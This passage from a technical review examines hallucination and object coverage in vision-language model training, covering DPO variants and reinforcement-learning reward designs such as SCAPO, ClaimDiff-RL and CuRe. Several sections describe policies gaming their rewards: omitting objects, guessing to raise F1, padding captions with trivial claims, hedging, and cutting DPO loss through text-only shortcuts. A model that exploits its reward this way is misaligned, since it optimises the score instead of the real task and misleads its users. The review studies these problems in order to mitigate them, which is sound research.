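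Other training methods have reduced hallucination without losing coverage. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* lists results for three of them on LLaVA-1.5-7B. HALVA, which penalizes only the hallucinated phrases, lowered CHAIRi on AMBER from 7.6% to 6.6% and raised Cover from 51.7% to 53.0%. The other two methods add preferences between images. mDPO reached a CHAIRi of 4.4% and a Cover of 52.4%, and MFPO reached 4.1% and 55.7%. If these figures hold up under Lee's control, omission results from particular training choices, not from preference training as such.

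Lee's results come from a single older model, one prompt and greedy decoding, and both COCO sets draw on the same collection of photographs. The results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026. The measures cover only objects, so they can't show whether the checkpoints describe colors or spatial relations less fully. There is some evidence from LLaVA-1.6, a newer model in the same family. According to Lee, the developers of a method called CHiP found lower coverage at a similar caption length after training it.

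### When caution is worth the loss

Whether a less complete caption is worse depends on how harmful errors are. Suppose a caption gains one point for each correct object and loses $c$ points for each object it names that isn't in the image. In the example with ten objects, the fuller caption scores $8 - 2c$ and the cautious one scores 6. The cautious caption is better when $c$ is above 1, meaning that a false object does more harm than a correct one does good.

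The same calculation favors the preference-trained models over a wider range of values of $c$. From the averages in Lee's table, RLAIF-V's captions score higher than the base model's once $c$ exceeds about 0.5. For CHAIR-DPO and CSR, the threshold is about 0.7. Restoring missing objects, of which 41% to 45% were correct, raises the score only if $c$ is below about 0.7 to 0.8. F1 doesn't include $c$, so a caption can be better for a particular use even if F1 is unchanged. Yue and colleagues defend their method's loss of recall on similar grounds, calling it "a beneficial compromise" because the model guesses less.

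Omitting an object can also be more dangerous than inventing one, for example when a blind pedestrian relies on a description of the street that leaves out a car. Someone searching a photo archive for bicycles also misses every photograph whose caption omits them. A single hallucination rate doesn't show how much omissions matter for a given use, and the scores behind RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO don't penalize them at all. Evasive answers do well on MMHal-Bench for the same reason. Lee suggests training on pairs with similar recall or rewarding verified objects. Other researchers had already tried coverage rewards in online reinforcement learning.

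Even where caution is useful, early stopping provides much of it without preference training. The case for training therefore depends on the improvement that remains at equal recall, which is clearest for RLAIF-V.

### The same trade-off without preference training

Hallucination and coverage can fall together even without a reward. Fazli and colleagues tested methods that need no retraining. They call this pattern "risk suppression", meaning that a method avoids errors by making the model commit to less. One method, CEI, adds information about the context to one of the model's layers during generation. With CEI, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRi on COCO fell from 14.8% to 9.5%, and its recall fell from 79.6% to 68.6%. RLAIF-V had about the same recall in Lee's tests but a much lower CHAIRi of 3.4%, though the two studies used different photographs.

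Methods that don't use preference training can also make captions name fewer objects without shortening them. With CEI, captions by InstructBLIP, another open vision-language model, went from an average of 102 tokens to 103, but recall fell from 75.7% to 69.2%. AFTER, which adjusts the model's attention, lengthened LLaVA-NeXT's captions from 173 to 216 tokens but lowered recall slightly, from 64.7% to 62.9%. Long captions that name fewer objects therefore don't by themselves show that a model has exploited a reward.

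Some methods did not follow the pattern. On AMBER, AFTER lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR from 7.4% to 6.4% and raised its Cover from 48.7% to 51.4%, though some of AFTER's components had been fitted to AMBER data. M3ID, which boosts words that depend on the image, raised LLaVA-1.5's recall on COCO from 79.6% to 82.2%, but CHAIRi also rose from 14.8% to 15.7%.

The general trade-off may arise because the objects a model is least sure of include both real and absent ones, so any method that makes the model more reluctant to mention them will remove some of each. The reward can't be the only cause, but it can affect how many objects the model leaves out. CHAIR-DPO's results with LLaVA-1.5-7B fit this explanation, since loosening the KL penalty reduced coverage further. To isolate the reward's contribution, researchers would have to train the same model on the same images with and without credit for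 correct objects, then compare the two versions at equal recall.

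## Cautious captions in online reinforcement learning and rewards for coverage

Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for reinforcement learning in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*. They trained InstructBLIP on the same COCO photographs with two rewards: 1 − CHAIRi, and F1, which also gives credit for naming the objects in the image. Both versions ended with similar hallucination rates, 6.3% and 6.8%, down from 27.1%. But recall fell from 71.3% to 20.6% with the first reward, and only to 70.2% with F1. The researchers ran each version once, but chance is unlikely to explain a 50-point gap in recall.

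This was online training, in which the policy keeps writing new captions and learns from their scores. The checkpoints in Lee's study learned from preference pairs instead and lost much less coverage. The scores in the online experiments below come from object labels or AI judges, not human votes.

### Fewer facts from a newer model

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, found the same tendency in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They compared GRPO, two of its variants (Dr. GRPO and DAPO) and their own method, SCAPO. Their Caption Score amounts to F1, calculated over all captions together. These are the results on AMBER:

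| Method | Caption Score | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 76.5 | 64.0 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | about 54–55 |
| Dr. GRPO | 68.3 | about 52–53 |
| DAPO | 61.1 | about 44–45 |
| SCAPO | 82.8 | 73.2 |

Long and colleagues give separate hallucination and coverage rates only for the base model and SCAPO. The other coverage figures follow from the Caption Scores, assuming training didn't raise the hallucination rate above the base model's 4.9%. SCAPO's hallucination rate was 4.8%, so its higher score comes almost entirely from coverage.

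A test that isn't limited to a list of objects gave a similar result. An AI judge split detailed captions into single facts and checked them. Captions from GRPO and DAPO were more accurate than the base model's but contained fewer facts, averaging 31.7 and 24.3 compared with 41.6. SCAPO's captions contained about as many facts as the base model's.

These results don't show whether the KL penalty contributed to the differences between the algorithms, because Long and colleagues don't list the KL setting of each run. They used a KL coefficient of 0.01 for SCAPO and say the other online methods shared its settings "where applicable". In the same study, training on preference pairs with plain DPO raised the Caption Score to 77.7 but lowered accuracy on yes/no questions, and a variant called OPA-DPO reached only 67.8.

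### Sparse labels and shared credit

Long and colleagues attribute the caution partly to sparse labels. COCO labels only 80 object types, so a policy gets no credit for correctly mentioning anything else. They therefore built DOPA (Dense Object Presence and Absence), which marks 160 types as present or absent in each of 5,000 COCO photographs. The types come from the model's own captions. Qwen3.6-27B labeled the images, and people checked 30 image–label pairs per type, revising the instructions until a fresh sample contained no errors. DOPA's labels could verify 5.1 objects per caption, compared with 2.7 for COCO's.

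The other cause they propose is that GRPO gives every token in a caption the same credit. Suppose a caption has four correct sentences and a fifth that mentions an invented object, and therefore scores below its group's average. The update then makes all five sentences less probable. A caption that mentions only a table contains no errors, so it becomes more probable.

Sparse labels can't be the main reason why GRPO lost coverage, because the GRPO runs also used DOPA's labels. SCAPO, in contrast, raised coverage on AMBER even with COCO's labels, from 64.0% to 66.1%, and raised it to 73.2% with DOPA's. The labels did affect which objects the policy learned to name. Training on COCO's labels raised coverage of COCO's own types from 64.3% to 78.8%, but coverage of DOPA's wider list only from 50.5% to 52.0%.

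Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SD-GRPO*, analyze the problem of shared credit mathematically. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Let $\hat{A}$ be the advantage of the whole answer and $\hat{A}_s$ the advantage of segment $s$ when scored separately. The mean squared difference between them is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{A} - \hat{A}_s)^2\big] = 2(1 - \kappa_s)$$

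where $\kappa_s$ is the correlation between the two. If an answer consists of seven independent segments whose rewards vary equally, and its reward is their average, then $\kappa_s$ is $1/\sqrt{7}$, or about 0.38. The mean squared difference is then 1.24, larger than the variance of the segment's own advantage, which is 1.

Kim and colleagues tested separate credit by having models describe three, five or seven photographs placed side by side. Scoring each description separately raised similarity to the reference descriptions by 1.2 to 2.8 points over GRPO, and the gains were larger with more photographs. For scientific figures whose parts share context, a mixture of separate and shared credit worked best. These experiments didn't measure hallucination or coverage.

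Models learn to say less because the score subtracts for errors and adds nothing for correct mentions. Shared credit makes learning noisier, but that noise alone doesn't favor short captions. If the segments are independent, a correct sentence gets less credit in samples with errors elsewhere in the caption and more in samples without them, and these effects cancel on average. The training curves in Long and colleagues' study fit this explanation. With a whole-caption penalty for hallucination, the hallucination rate fell to 4% and coverage dropped sharply. With the Caption Score as a whole-caption reward, coverage rose, but the hallucination rate also rose, to 17%.

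That last result seems to conflict with Nguyen and colleagues' success with F1. A likely explanation is that the two models started with different balances of precision and recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision ($P$) and recall ($R$), so it responds more to whichever is lower. For small changes, a point of recall raises F1 $(P/R)^2$ times as much as a point of precision. InstructBLIP started with 72.9% precision and 71.3% recall, so the two counted about equally. On DOPA's labels, Qwen2.5-VL started with 88.2% precision and 50.5% recall, so a point of recall raised F1 about three times as much as a point of precision. The policy could therefore raise its score by naming more objects, even if many of them were wrong.

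### Scoring each subsentence

SCAPO (Subsentence-level Credit Assignment for on-Policy Optimization) splits a caption into subsentences, which may be shorter than full sentences, and scores each one separately:

$$r_j = \begin{cases} -r_h\,\lambda_h(n_j^{\text{hal}}) & \text{if it names an absent object} \\ -r_{\text{reg}} & \text{if it names no listed object} \\ r_g\,\lambda_g(n_j^{\text{new}}) + r_{\text{rep}}\,\lambda_g(n_j^{\text{rep}}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

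For subsentence $j$, $n_j^{\text{hal}}$ is the number of objects it names that are absent from the image, $n_j^{\text{new}}$ the number of objects correctly named for the first time, and $n_j^{\text{rep}}$ the number of correct repeats. The four coefficients $r_h$, $r_{\text{reg}}$, $r_g$ and $r_{\text{rep}}$ set the size of each reward or penalty, and the functions $\lambda_h$ and $\lambda_g$ determine how it grows with the count. The resulting score applies only to the tokens of that subsentence. Unlike GRPO, SCAPO doesn't compare this score with those of other captions.

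The kitchen photograph illustrates the calculation, with each sentence counted as one subsentence. The first column of scores uses coefficients of 1 for new objects, 0.2 for repeats and 1 for hallucinations, and counts every object. The second column uses the settings from the training runs.

| Sentence | New | Repeated | Absent | Example score | Score in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bowl and a mug stand on a table. | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 1 |
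| Behind the table hangs a clock. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 1 |
| A cat sits beside the mug. | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.0 | −1 |

The invented cat counts as an error despite the correct mention of the mug, but it doesn't reduce the credit for the first two sentences. A fourth sentence about the kitchen's calm mood would get −0.1 in training.

The training runs gave no credit for repeats and used $\min(n, 1)$ for both functions. A subsentence therefore earned the same reward for three new objects as for one, and the same penalty for three invented objects as for one.

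Long and colleagues tested parts of the reward on MMHal-Bench, where SCAPO lowered the share of answers with a hallucination from 39.6% for the base model to 33.3%. Giving repeats full credit raised the share to 37.5%, and dropping the penalty for naming no objects raised it to 34.4%. Letting correct objects offset invented ones left it at 33.3%. The test has only 96 questions, so the largest difference between SCAPO and a variant is four answers, which is weak evidence for the individual choices. The overall method also helped a newer model, Qwen3-VL, but by less, raising its Caption Score on AMBER from 76.0 to 78.8.

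### Rewards for individual claims

A list of objects says nothing about colors, positions or text in the image. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) instead compares the policy's caption with a reference caption written by Gemini 3 Pro. The same model lists the differences, checks each one against the image, and grades any error on either side as minor, medium or major. A missing detail usually counts as medium and an invented one as major. The method has two alternative rewards:

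$$R_{\text{relative}} = \frac12 - \frac12\cdot\frac{E_A - E_B}{w_{\max} D}, \qquad R_{\text{actor}} = 1 - \frac{E_A}{w_{\max} D}$$

$E_A$ and $E_B$ are the weighted error totals for the policy's caption and the reference, $D$ is the number of differences, and $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight. The fraction in the relative reward lies between −1 and 1. Suppose there are four differences, and the policy has invented one detail, with a weight of 1.6, while the reference has omitted two, with a weight of 1.25 each. The relative reward is then 0.57 and the actor-only reward is 0.75.

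In both cases, GRPO still applies a single number to the whole caption, so the experiment changes what the reward counts but not how credit is shared. The researchers started from a Qwen3-VL-32B model fine-tuned on detailed captions and compared these rewards with a simple 0–10 rating by Gemini. On a captioning benchmark covering objects, counts, colors and other details, the fine-tuned model had an average F1 of 69.5. Training on the rating lowered this to 67.9 when Gemini was given the reference and to 65.8 when it wasn't. The actor-only reward left it nearly unchanged at 69.3, and the relative reward raised it to 71.5.

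The simple ratings also led to shorter captions with more missing facts. This may partly reflect their instructions, which told Gemini to penalize hallucination more than omission. The weights in the relative reward had a similar effect, as a test on 160 images shows:

| Weights (minor, medium, major) | Hallucinations per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
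| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Separating the claims thus lets developers choose how to balance the two kinds of error, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. Gemini supplied both the references and the reward, and it also judged this test. Human experts checked about 300 of its labels and agreed with 87% of them. GPT-5.2's counts correlated with Gemini's at 0.54 for hallucinations but only 0.33 for missing facts, so the omission figures are less certain.

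*Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents CuRe, which splits the policy's video caption into separate claims. An AI model checks the claims against the video and matches the supported ones to claims in a reference caption. Precision gives full credit to supported claims that match the reference and half credit to other supported claims. Recall measures how much of the reference the caption covers, with limited credit for extra details. The reward is 0.7 times precision plus 0.3 times recall, minus a penalty for making far more claims than the reference does.

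The researchers trained the same captioner with different versions of the reward. The first three columns are from DREAM-1K, which checks the events in a caption. The last is from VCapsBench, which tests how many questions about the video can be answered from a caption.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 | VCapsBench coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 31.37 | 38.75 | 34.67 | 77.51 |
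| Whole-caption rating | 36.53 | 38.35 | 37.42 | 77.27 |
| Precision only | 43.09 | 34.59 | 38.38 | 77.76 |
| Recall only | 36.35 | 39.93 | 38.06 | 78.48 |
| Full CuRe reward | 48.21 | 36.26 | 41.39 | 78.60 |

The precision-only version lost 4.2 points of recall on DREAM-1K compared with fine-tuning alone. The full reward reduced this loss to 2.5 points. On VCapsBench, even the precision-only version covered slightly more than the fine-tuned model, so the loss depends on what the benchmark counts.

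Surprisingly, the full reward also produced higher precision than the precision-only version. The length penalty may have contributed, since Gao and colleagues list it for the full reward but not for the single-term versions. They also ran each version only once, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

### How policies can exploit coverage rewards

When a reward gives credit for coverage, a policy can sometimes raise it by guessing. Suppose a photograph contains ten objects, and a caption names eight, six of them correctly. Its F1 is 0.67. Naming one more object raises F1 to 0.74 if the object is there and lowers it to 0.63 if it isn't. A guess therefore raises F1 on average if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. In general, the break-even chance is half the current F1.

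This also helps explain why F1 barely changed in Lee's tests. At the base model's F1, the break-even chance was about 38%, close to the share of omitted object types that were in the images.

A language prior can supply many guesses, such as chairs around a table, that are good enough for an F1 reward. SCAPO's stricter reward adds 1 point if an object named alone in a subsentence is present and subtracts 1 if it is absent, so a guess gains points on average only if the object is more likely to be present than absent.

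A policy can also exploit a coverage reward by listing true but unimportant details. Gao and colleagues found that their policy did this when they didn't limit the credit for details outside the reference. Suppose the reference contains ten claims, and a caption matches six and adds 20 minor but correct ones. If each extra claim adds half a point to both the numerator and the denominator, recall is $(6+10)/(10+10)$, or 80%. CuRe credits at most as many extra claims as the number of reference claims the caption missed, which is four here. Recall is then $(6+2)/(10+2)$, or 67%, compared with 60% without any extra claims.

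Experiments outside captioning show the same behavior. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to write critiques like those of human reviewers. When its reward measured recall, it wrote too many critiques, and its benchmark results got worse. An F1 reward didn't solve the problem, because the model repeated identical critiques after longer training. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses a similar weakness in rewards that check answers against a list of required points. It adds a term for the share of the answer that is both correct and necessary, so true but needless additions also lower the score.

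Nguyen and colleagues warn that a reward based only on objects could turn image captions into bare lists. They used a KL penalty to keep the wording close to the original model's, but didn't test the reward without it. After training with the F1 reward, captions averaged 81 tokens, down from 110, so the policy wasn't gaining coverage by writing more. The captions' SPICE score, which measures agreement with human captions, rose only from 10.9 to 11.0.

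A policy can also avoid errors by hedging, for example by writing that an object is "possibly" a mug. *ClaimDiff-RL* allows one such expression per 90 words and reduces the reward by about 10% for each further one. With this penalty, the policy used 0.89 hedging expressions per 100 words, compared with 1.75 without it. Hallucinations fell from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption, and missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80. A caption with no detected differences gets a neutral reward instead of full marks, so a caption can't score perfectly by being too vague to dispute. The researchers warn that policies might still repeat safe details or hedge in words their detector misses. They stopped training all versions at step 200 because performance declined after that.

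SCAPO's settings also leave some gaps. A subsentence that lists many objects earns no more than one that names a single object, but a series of short clauses that each name one new object could earn full credit for every clause. Objects outside the 160 listed types don't count. A subsentence that names only such objects gets −0.1, whether they are real or invented, so the penalty for inventing an unlisted object is a tenth of the penalty for inventing a listed one. Long and colleagues don't report how often the model strung together short clauses in this way or invented unlisted objects. However, SCAPO's captions were also more accurate than the base model's in the test that counted all facts, which makes widespread invention outside the list unlikely.

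## Answers that rely on language instead of the image

Rewards based on object labels, like SCAPO's, depend on what is in the photograph. DPO instead compares two answers to the same image, and their wording alone often reveals which one is better. The policy can then lower its loss without making better use of the image. It may still rely on its language prior and describe the green bananas in the kitchen photograph as yellow.

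### Lowering the DPO loss without looking

For one preference pair, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(u)$, where the margin $u$ is the chosen answer's implicit reward, $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_w\mid I,x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid I,x)\big)$, minus the rejected answer's. Both rewards are conditioned on the same image $I$. For example, if the question is what is on the kitchen table, the chosen answer might be "A bowl of bananas and a mug" and the rejected one "A bowl of bananas, a mug and a small elephant." A person could rank these answers without seeing the image. If the policy makes the rejected answer 1,000 times less probable and leaves the chosen one unchanged, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin rises from 0 to 0.69 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.41. The policy can achieve the same reduction without using the image, by learning only that elephants don't stand on kitchen tables.

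A pair that contrasts a white mug with a blue one is harder to rank from the text alone, if blue mugs also appear in the chosen answers. But many datasets contain few such pairs. *P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues) describes existing preference pairs as often "vision-agnostic". Separate reward models can learn the same text shortcuts, but in DPO the policy learns them directly.

### Training with and without images

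In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) named this problem unconditional preference, meaning that the policy learns which answer is better without considering the image. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with all images removed. On MMHal-Bench, the model trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

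The images in the training data therefore added nothing measurable on this benchmark. But the benchmark is small, and ordinary DPO raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, so there was little improvement that the images could have contributed to. This result doesn't show that DPO taught the model to ignore images it had used before.

Their method, mDPO, adds two terms to the DPO loss. One compares the same answer under two images:

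$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid I,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid I',x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid I',x)}\right)$$

Here $I'$ is a degraded image, by default a random crop of less than 20% of the original. The text is the same on both sides of the comparison. If training changes the answer's probability by the same factor under both images, the two terms cancel and the loss stays at $\log 2$, or 0.69. The policy can lower the loss only if the two factors differ.

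The other term is an anchor, which encourages the policy to keep the chosen answer's implicit reward positive:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid I,x)} - \delta\right)$$

With the default $\delta = 0$, this loss is 0.13 for a reward of 2, 0.69 for a reward of 0, and 2.13 for a reward of −2. It penalizes a fall in the chosen answer's probability but doesn't prevent it.

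The ablation on Bunny shows how much each term contributed. Object HalBench applies CHAIR to 300 image descriptions.

| Training | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination (%) | Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.28 | 56 | 44.3 |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53 | 40.3 |
| DPO and image comparison | 2.50 | 48 | 34.3 |
| mDPO (all three) | 2.96 | 42 | 27.0 |

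The image comparison helped more than the anchor, but together they raised the MMHal-Bench score by 0.68, more than twice the sum of their separate gains. This may be because, without the anchor, the policy can satisfy the image comparison by making the answer less probable under both images, as long as the probability drops more under the degraded one.

Half of mDPO's gain over DPO on MMHal-Bench came from one of the eight question types, questions with a false premise about the picture. The score on these rose from 1.50 to 4.17, while the score on questions about attributes, such as color, fell from 3.25 to 3.08. Rejecting a false premise requires the image, so this is some evidence of better grounding. But a policy that had become more likely to contradict the question would also score higher, and the benchmark has only 12 questions of each type.

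Bunny's descriptions also became less complete. On AMBER, the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 64.9% to 37.7%, but Cover also fell, from 75.6% to 67.4%. DPO alone lowered Cover only to 74.1%. Wang and colleagues call the loss minor given the reduction in hallucination, but early stopping might reproduce part of that reduction. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share fell from 34.7% to 24.5% without any loss in Cover.

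### Shortcuts in the image comparison

Comparing images also lets the policy learn a new shortcut, lowering an answer's probability whenever the image looks cropped or artificial, regardless of the objects in it. In mDPO's ablations, 27.0% of Object HalBench descriptions contained a hallucination when the degraded images used in training were small crops, compared with 40.7% when they were unrelated photographs, perhaps because an unrelated photograph is too easy to recognize as wrong.

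Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, reduced these cues by having an AI model edit one detail of each photograph, such as an object's color. The edited images had an average similarity to the originals of 94.7 on a 100-point scale, compared with 72.9 for images generated from text.

They also point out a mathematical problem with comparing images. In ordinary DPO, the rescaling factor $Z(I,x)$ cancels because both answers are about the same image. With two images, the derivation leaves an extra term, $\beta\log\big(Z(I,x)/Z(I',x)\big)$, which mDPO omits. If this term is −2 for some pair, a margin of 1 in the loss corresponds to a true reward difference of −1. Their method, IC-VCO, avoids this by putting both images in one prompt and telling the model which one to use. Training then compares two answers in the same context, so the factor cancels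 again.

Deng and colleagues tested the methods on two 7-billion-parameter models, using generated and edited images. The scores are averages over five benchmarks for hallucination and perception.

| Training | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, generated | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, edited | LLaVA-OneVision, generated | LLaVA-OneVision, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.14 | 59.14 | 62.46 | 62.46 |
| DPO | 60.32 | 60.40 | 64.97 | 66.08 |
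| mDPO | 61.64 | 62.02 | 65.70 | 66.24 |
| IC-VCO | 62.83 | 63.35 | 66.26 | 66.82 |

Ordinary DPO improved both models. On LLaVA-OneVision with edited images, it came within 0.2 points of mDPO, perhaps because those pairs differ in a visual detail that the text doesn't reveal. mDPO still did better on the other model.

The practical importance of the omitted term is less clear. A loss that compared only images scored 1.97 points below ordinary DPO with generated images and 0.56 points below with edited ones. But the two losses also differ in what they compare, so the gaps may have another cause. Removing the anchor from IC-VCO lowered the average from 63.35 to 61.15, the largest drop in the ablation.

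### When the chosen answer also loses probability

The anchor is meant to prevent likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answer becomes less probable during training along with the rejected one. This can happen because the two answers often share most of their words. If the chosen answer mentions "a white mug beside a bowl of bananas" and the rejected one "a blue mug beside a bowl of bananas", training against the rejected answer can also lower the probability of the words "bowl" and "bananas".

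Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, argue that this damages visual grounding. In their account, which they call Visual Anchor Collapse, the correct visual details shared by both answers lose probability, and phrases that are common in text gain it. Their remedy, Asymmetric Constrained Preference Optimization, weakens the push against the rejected answer once the margin is large enough:

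$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACPO}} = -\log\sigma(r_w - \alpha\, r_l), \qquad \alpha = \frac{r_w - \delta\,(|y_w|+|y_l|)}{r_l}$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, and $\delta = 0.1$ sets the target margin per token. Training treats $\alpha$ as a constant and keeps it between 0.3 and 0.95. Suppose each answer has 100 tokens, so the target is 20, and the rewards are 10 and −20. Then $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the rejected answer has half its usual influence on the update. If the margin is below the target, $\alpha$ stays at its upper limit and the loss is close to ordinary DPO.

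When DPO was used to train on 320,000 of the company's own preference pairs, the reward for chosen answers first rose, then fell to about +2, while the reward for rejected answers fell to −25. With ACPO, the rewards ended near +10 for chosen answers and −20 for rejected ones. Because +2 is still positive, the chosen answers remained more probable under DPO than under the reference model. DPO lost part of an earlier gain, which is much milder than the word "collapse" suggests.

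On POPE, DPO lowered the score of InternVL3-14B from 88.5 to 86.9, and ACPO raised it to 89.2. When Huang and colleagues removed the weakening factor from ACPO, the score fell back to 86.9. This supports the method but doesn't establish why it works, because they didn't measure which answers gained the lost probability. IPO, a related method that hardly changed the chosen answer's reward, kept the 14-billion-parameter model's POPE score at 88.7 but lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's from 88.8 to 85.6. A stable reward for the chosen answer may help, but it doesn't guarantee that the model recognizes objects as well as before.

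Easy pairs such as the one with the elephant may also distort training. *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that obviously wrong rejected answers can keep doing so even when their loss is negligible.

### Rejected answers that come from missing visual information

Another approach still compares answers, but the rejected ones depend on the language prior. In *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) generated these by hiding the image from LLaVA-1.5-7B. They also hid the question to produce rejected answers full of irrelevant visual details. DPO on these pairs trains the policy to avoid what it would have written without one of its inputs.

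However, an answer written without the image can be correct. A model that assumes bears are brown will answer correctly about a brown bear and wrongly about a polar bear. Rejecting its answer about the brown bear would teach the policy something false. The researchers therefore use a loss that gives less weight to pairs the policy strongly disagrees with:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NaPO}} = \frac{1 - \sigma(u)^q}{q}$$

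As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the DPO loss. For larger $q$, each pair's influence on the update is $\sigma(u)^q$ times its influence in DPO. If the policy assigns a probability of 0.1 to the labeled preference, $q = 1$ reduces that pair's influence to a tenth of what it would be in DPO. The method adjusts $q$ during training according to the average margin in each batch. The new data and loss together improved results on VLind-Bench, a test of language priors, by about 19% compared with DPO on the original data. The loss doesn't distinguish mislabeled pairs from pairs the policy has yet to learn, so it may also reduce the influence of useful corrections.

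Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining*, created rejected answers by altering the image instead of hiding it. Their method, MBPO, changes the pixels slightly in 20 steps, each chosen to make the correct answer less probable. The model's answer to the question about the altered image becomes the rejected answer. For an image of a castle-like structure, Qwen2-VL-7B named the Colosseum and the Pantheon after these changes, but answered only that there was a castle after random noise. The specific, plausible error is more useful as a rejected answer.

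To select the chosen answers, the researchers used a measure called image information gain:

$$\text{IIG} = \log \pi(y\mid I,x) - \log \pi(y\mid I_0,x)$$

where $I_0$ is a blank image. If an answer is ten times as probable with the real image as with the blank one, its gain is 2.3. They kept 10,000 existing answers with high gains. They added about 2,000 yes/no and multiple-choice questions, for which the policy wrote 16 answers each and a program rewarded the correct ones.

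MBPO lowered the share of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's descriptions with a hallucinated object from 14.1% to 6.4%. Pairs made with altered images alone lowered it to 7.5%, compared with 12.4% for pairs made with random noise. The automatically checked questions alone, without any special treatment of the image, lowered it to 9.1%, so a large part of the improvement is possible without correcting an imbalance between text and image. Liu and colleagues also show that the information gain of chosen answers rose during training, as expected when the loss rewards those answers with the real image present.

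### Ranking answers by a visual measure

*PerPO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaces human preference labels with scores computed from known answers. For locating objects, the model proposes 20 boxes for the same object, and each is scored by its overlap with the correct box. For reading text, the model's transcription is scored by how many edits it would take to correct it.

PerPO then compares every pair of answers in the list and gives more weight to larger differences in score:

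$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PerPO}} = -\sum_{s_i > s_j} w_{ij}\,\log\sigma(u_{ij}), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(s_i-s_j)^\gamma}{\sum_{s_k>s_l}(s_k-s_l)^\gamma}$$

Here $s_i$ is the visual score of answer $i$, $u_{ij}$ is the DPO margin between answers $i$ and $j$, and $\gamma$ is a constant. For three boxes with overlaps of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and $\gamma = 1$, the comparison between the best and worst boxes gets a weight of 0.5, and the other two comparisons get 0.25 each. Wording helps little in ranking boxes because the answers differ only in their coordinates.

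Zhu and colleagues ran PerPO and DPO with and without image input. Removing the image made a larger difference for PerPO, which suggests that its gains depend more on the image. On RefCOCOg, a test of locating objects from descriptions, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 49.3% to 55.1% with DPO and to 59.6% with PerPO.

The improvement in localization hardly carried over to open questions. On MMHal-Bench, the share of answers with a hallucination rose from 54% to 57% with PerPO and to 62% with DPO. With the newer LLaVA-OneVision, that share fell from 41% to 37% with PerPO. A visual score makes training depend on the image for the task it measures, but a policy that can place a box around a mug may still guess the mug's contents.

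### Adding a caption as context

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, studied pairs that came with an accurate caption in addition to the image. They measured how much the caption widened the policy's margin between the chosen and rejected answers, calling the difference contextual preference gain:

$$\text{CPG} = u(I,x,c) - u(I,x)$$

where $c$ is the caption. On 2,000 training examples, this gain was close to zero for DPO and two related methods. The researchers conclude that these methods are "context-blind". But if the image already makes clear that the mug is white, a caption that repeats this shouldn't widen the margin much. A gain near zero may therefore mean that the policy has used the image well.

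C²-DPO rewards a positive gain (CPG). It combines the DPO loss with the caption, the DPO loss without it, and $-\log\sigma(\text{CPG})$. The loss without the caption prevents the policy from increasing the gain only by ranking answers badly when the caption is missing. With Qwen2-VL-2B, 16.1% of Object HalBench responses contained a hallucination before training, 2.5% after DPO with captions and 1.6% after C²-DPO. On AMBER, the shares were 35.5%, 17.5% and 16.1%.

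Ko and colleagues tested a variant closer to the problem of ignored images, in which they removed the image and kept the caption. It also reached 1.6% on Object HalBench, but its 18.2% on AMBER was slightly worse than the result for DPO with captions. The method's best results therefore come from making better use of captions during training, and they provide little evidence on whether the policy relies more on the image.

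### When a video model stops using the order of events

Most of these studies test a model only after training. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, tracked Qwen3-VL-8B during reinforcement learning on video questions. A program checked the answers, so this experiment involved no preferences.

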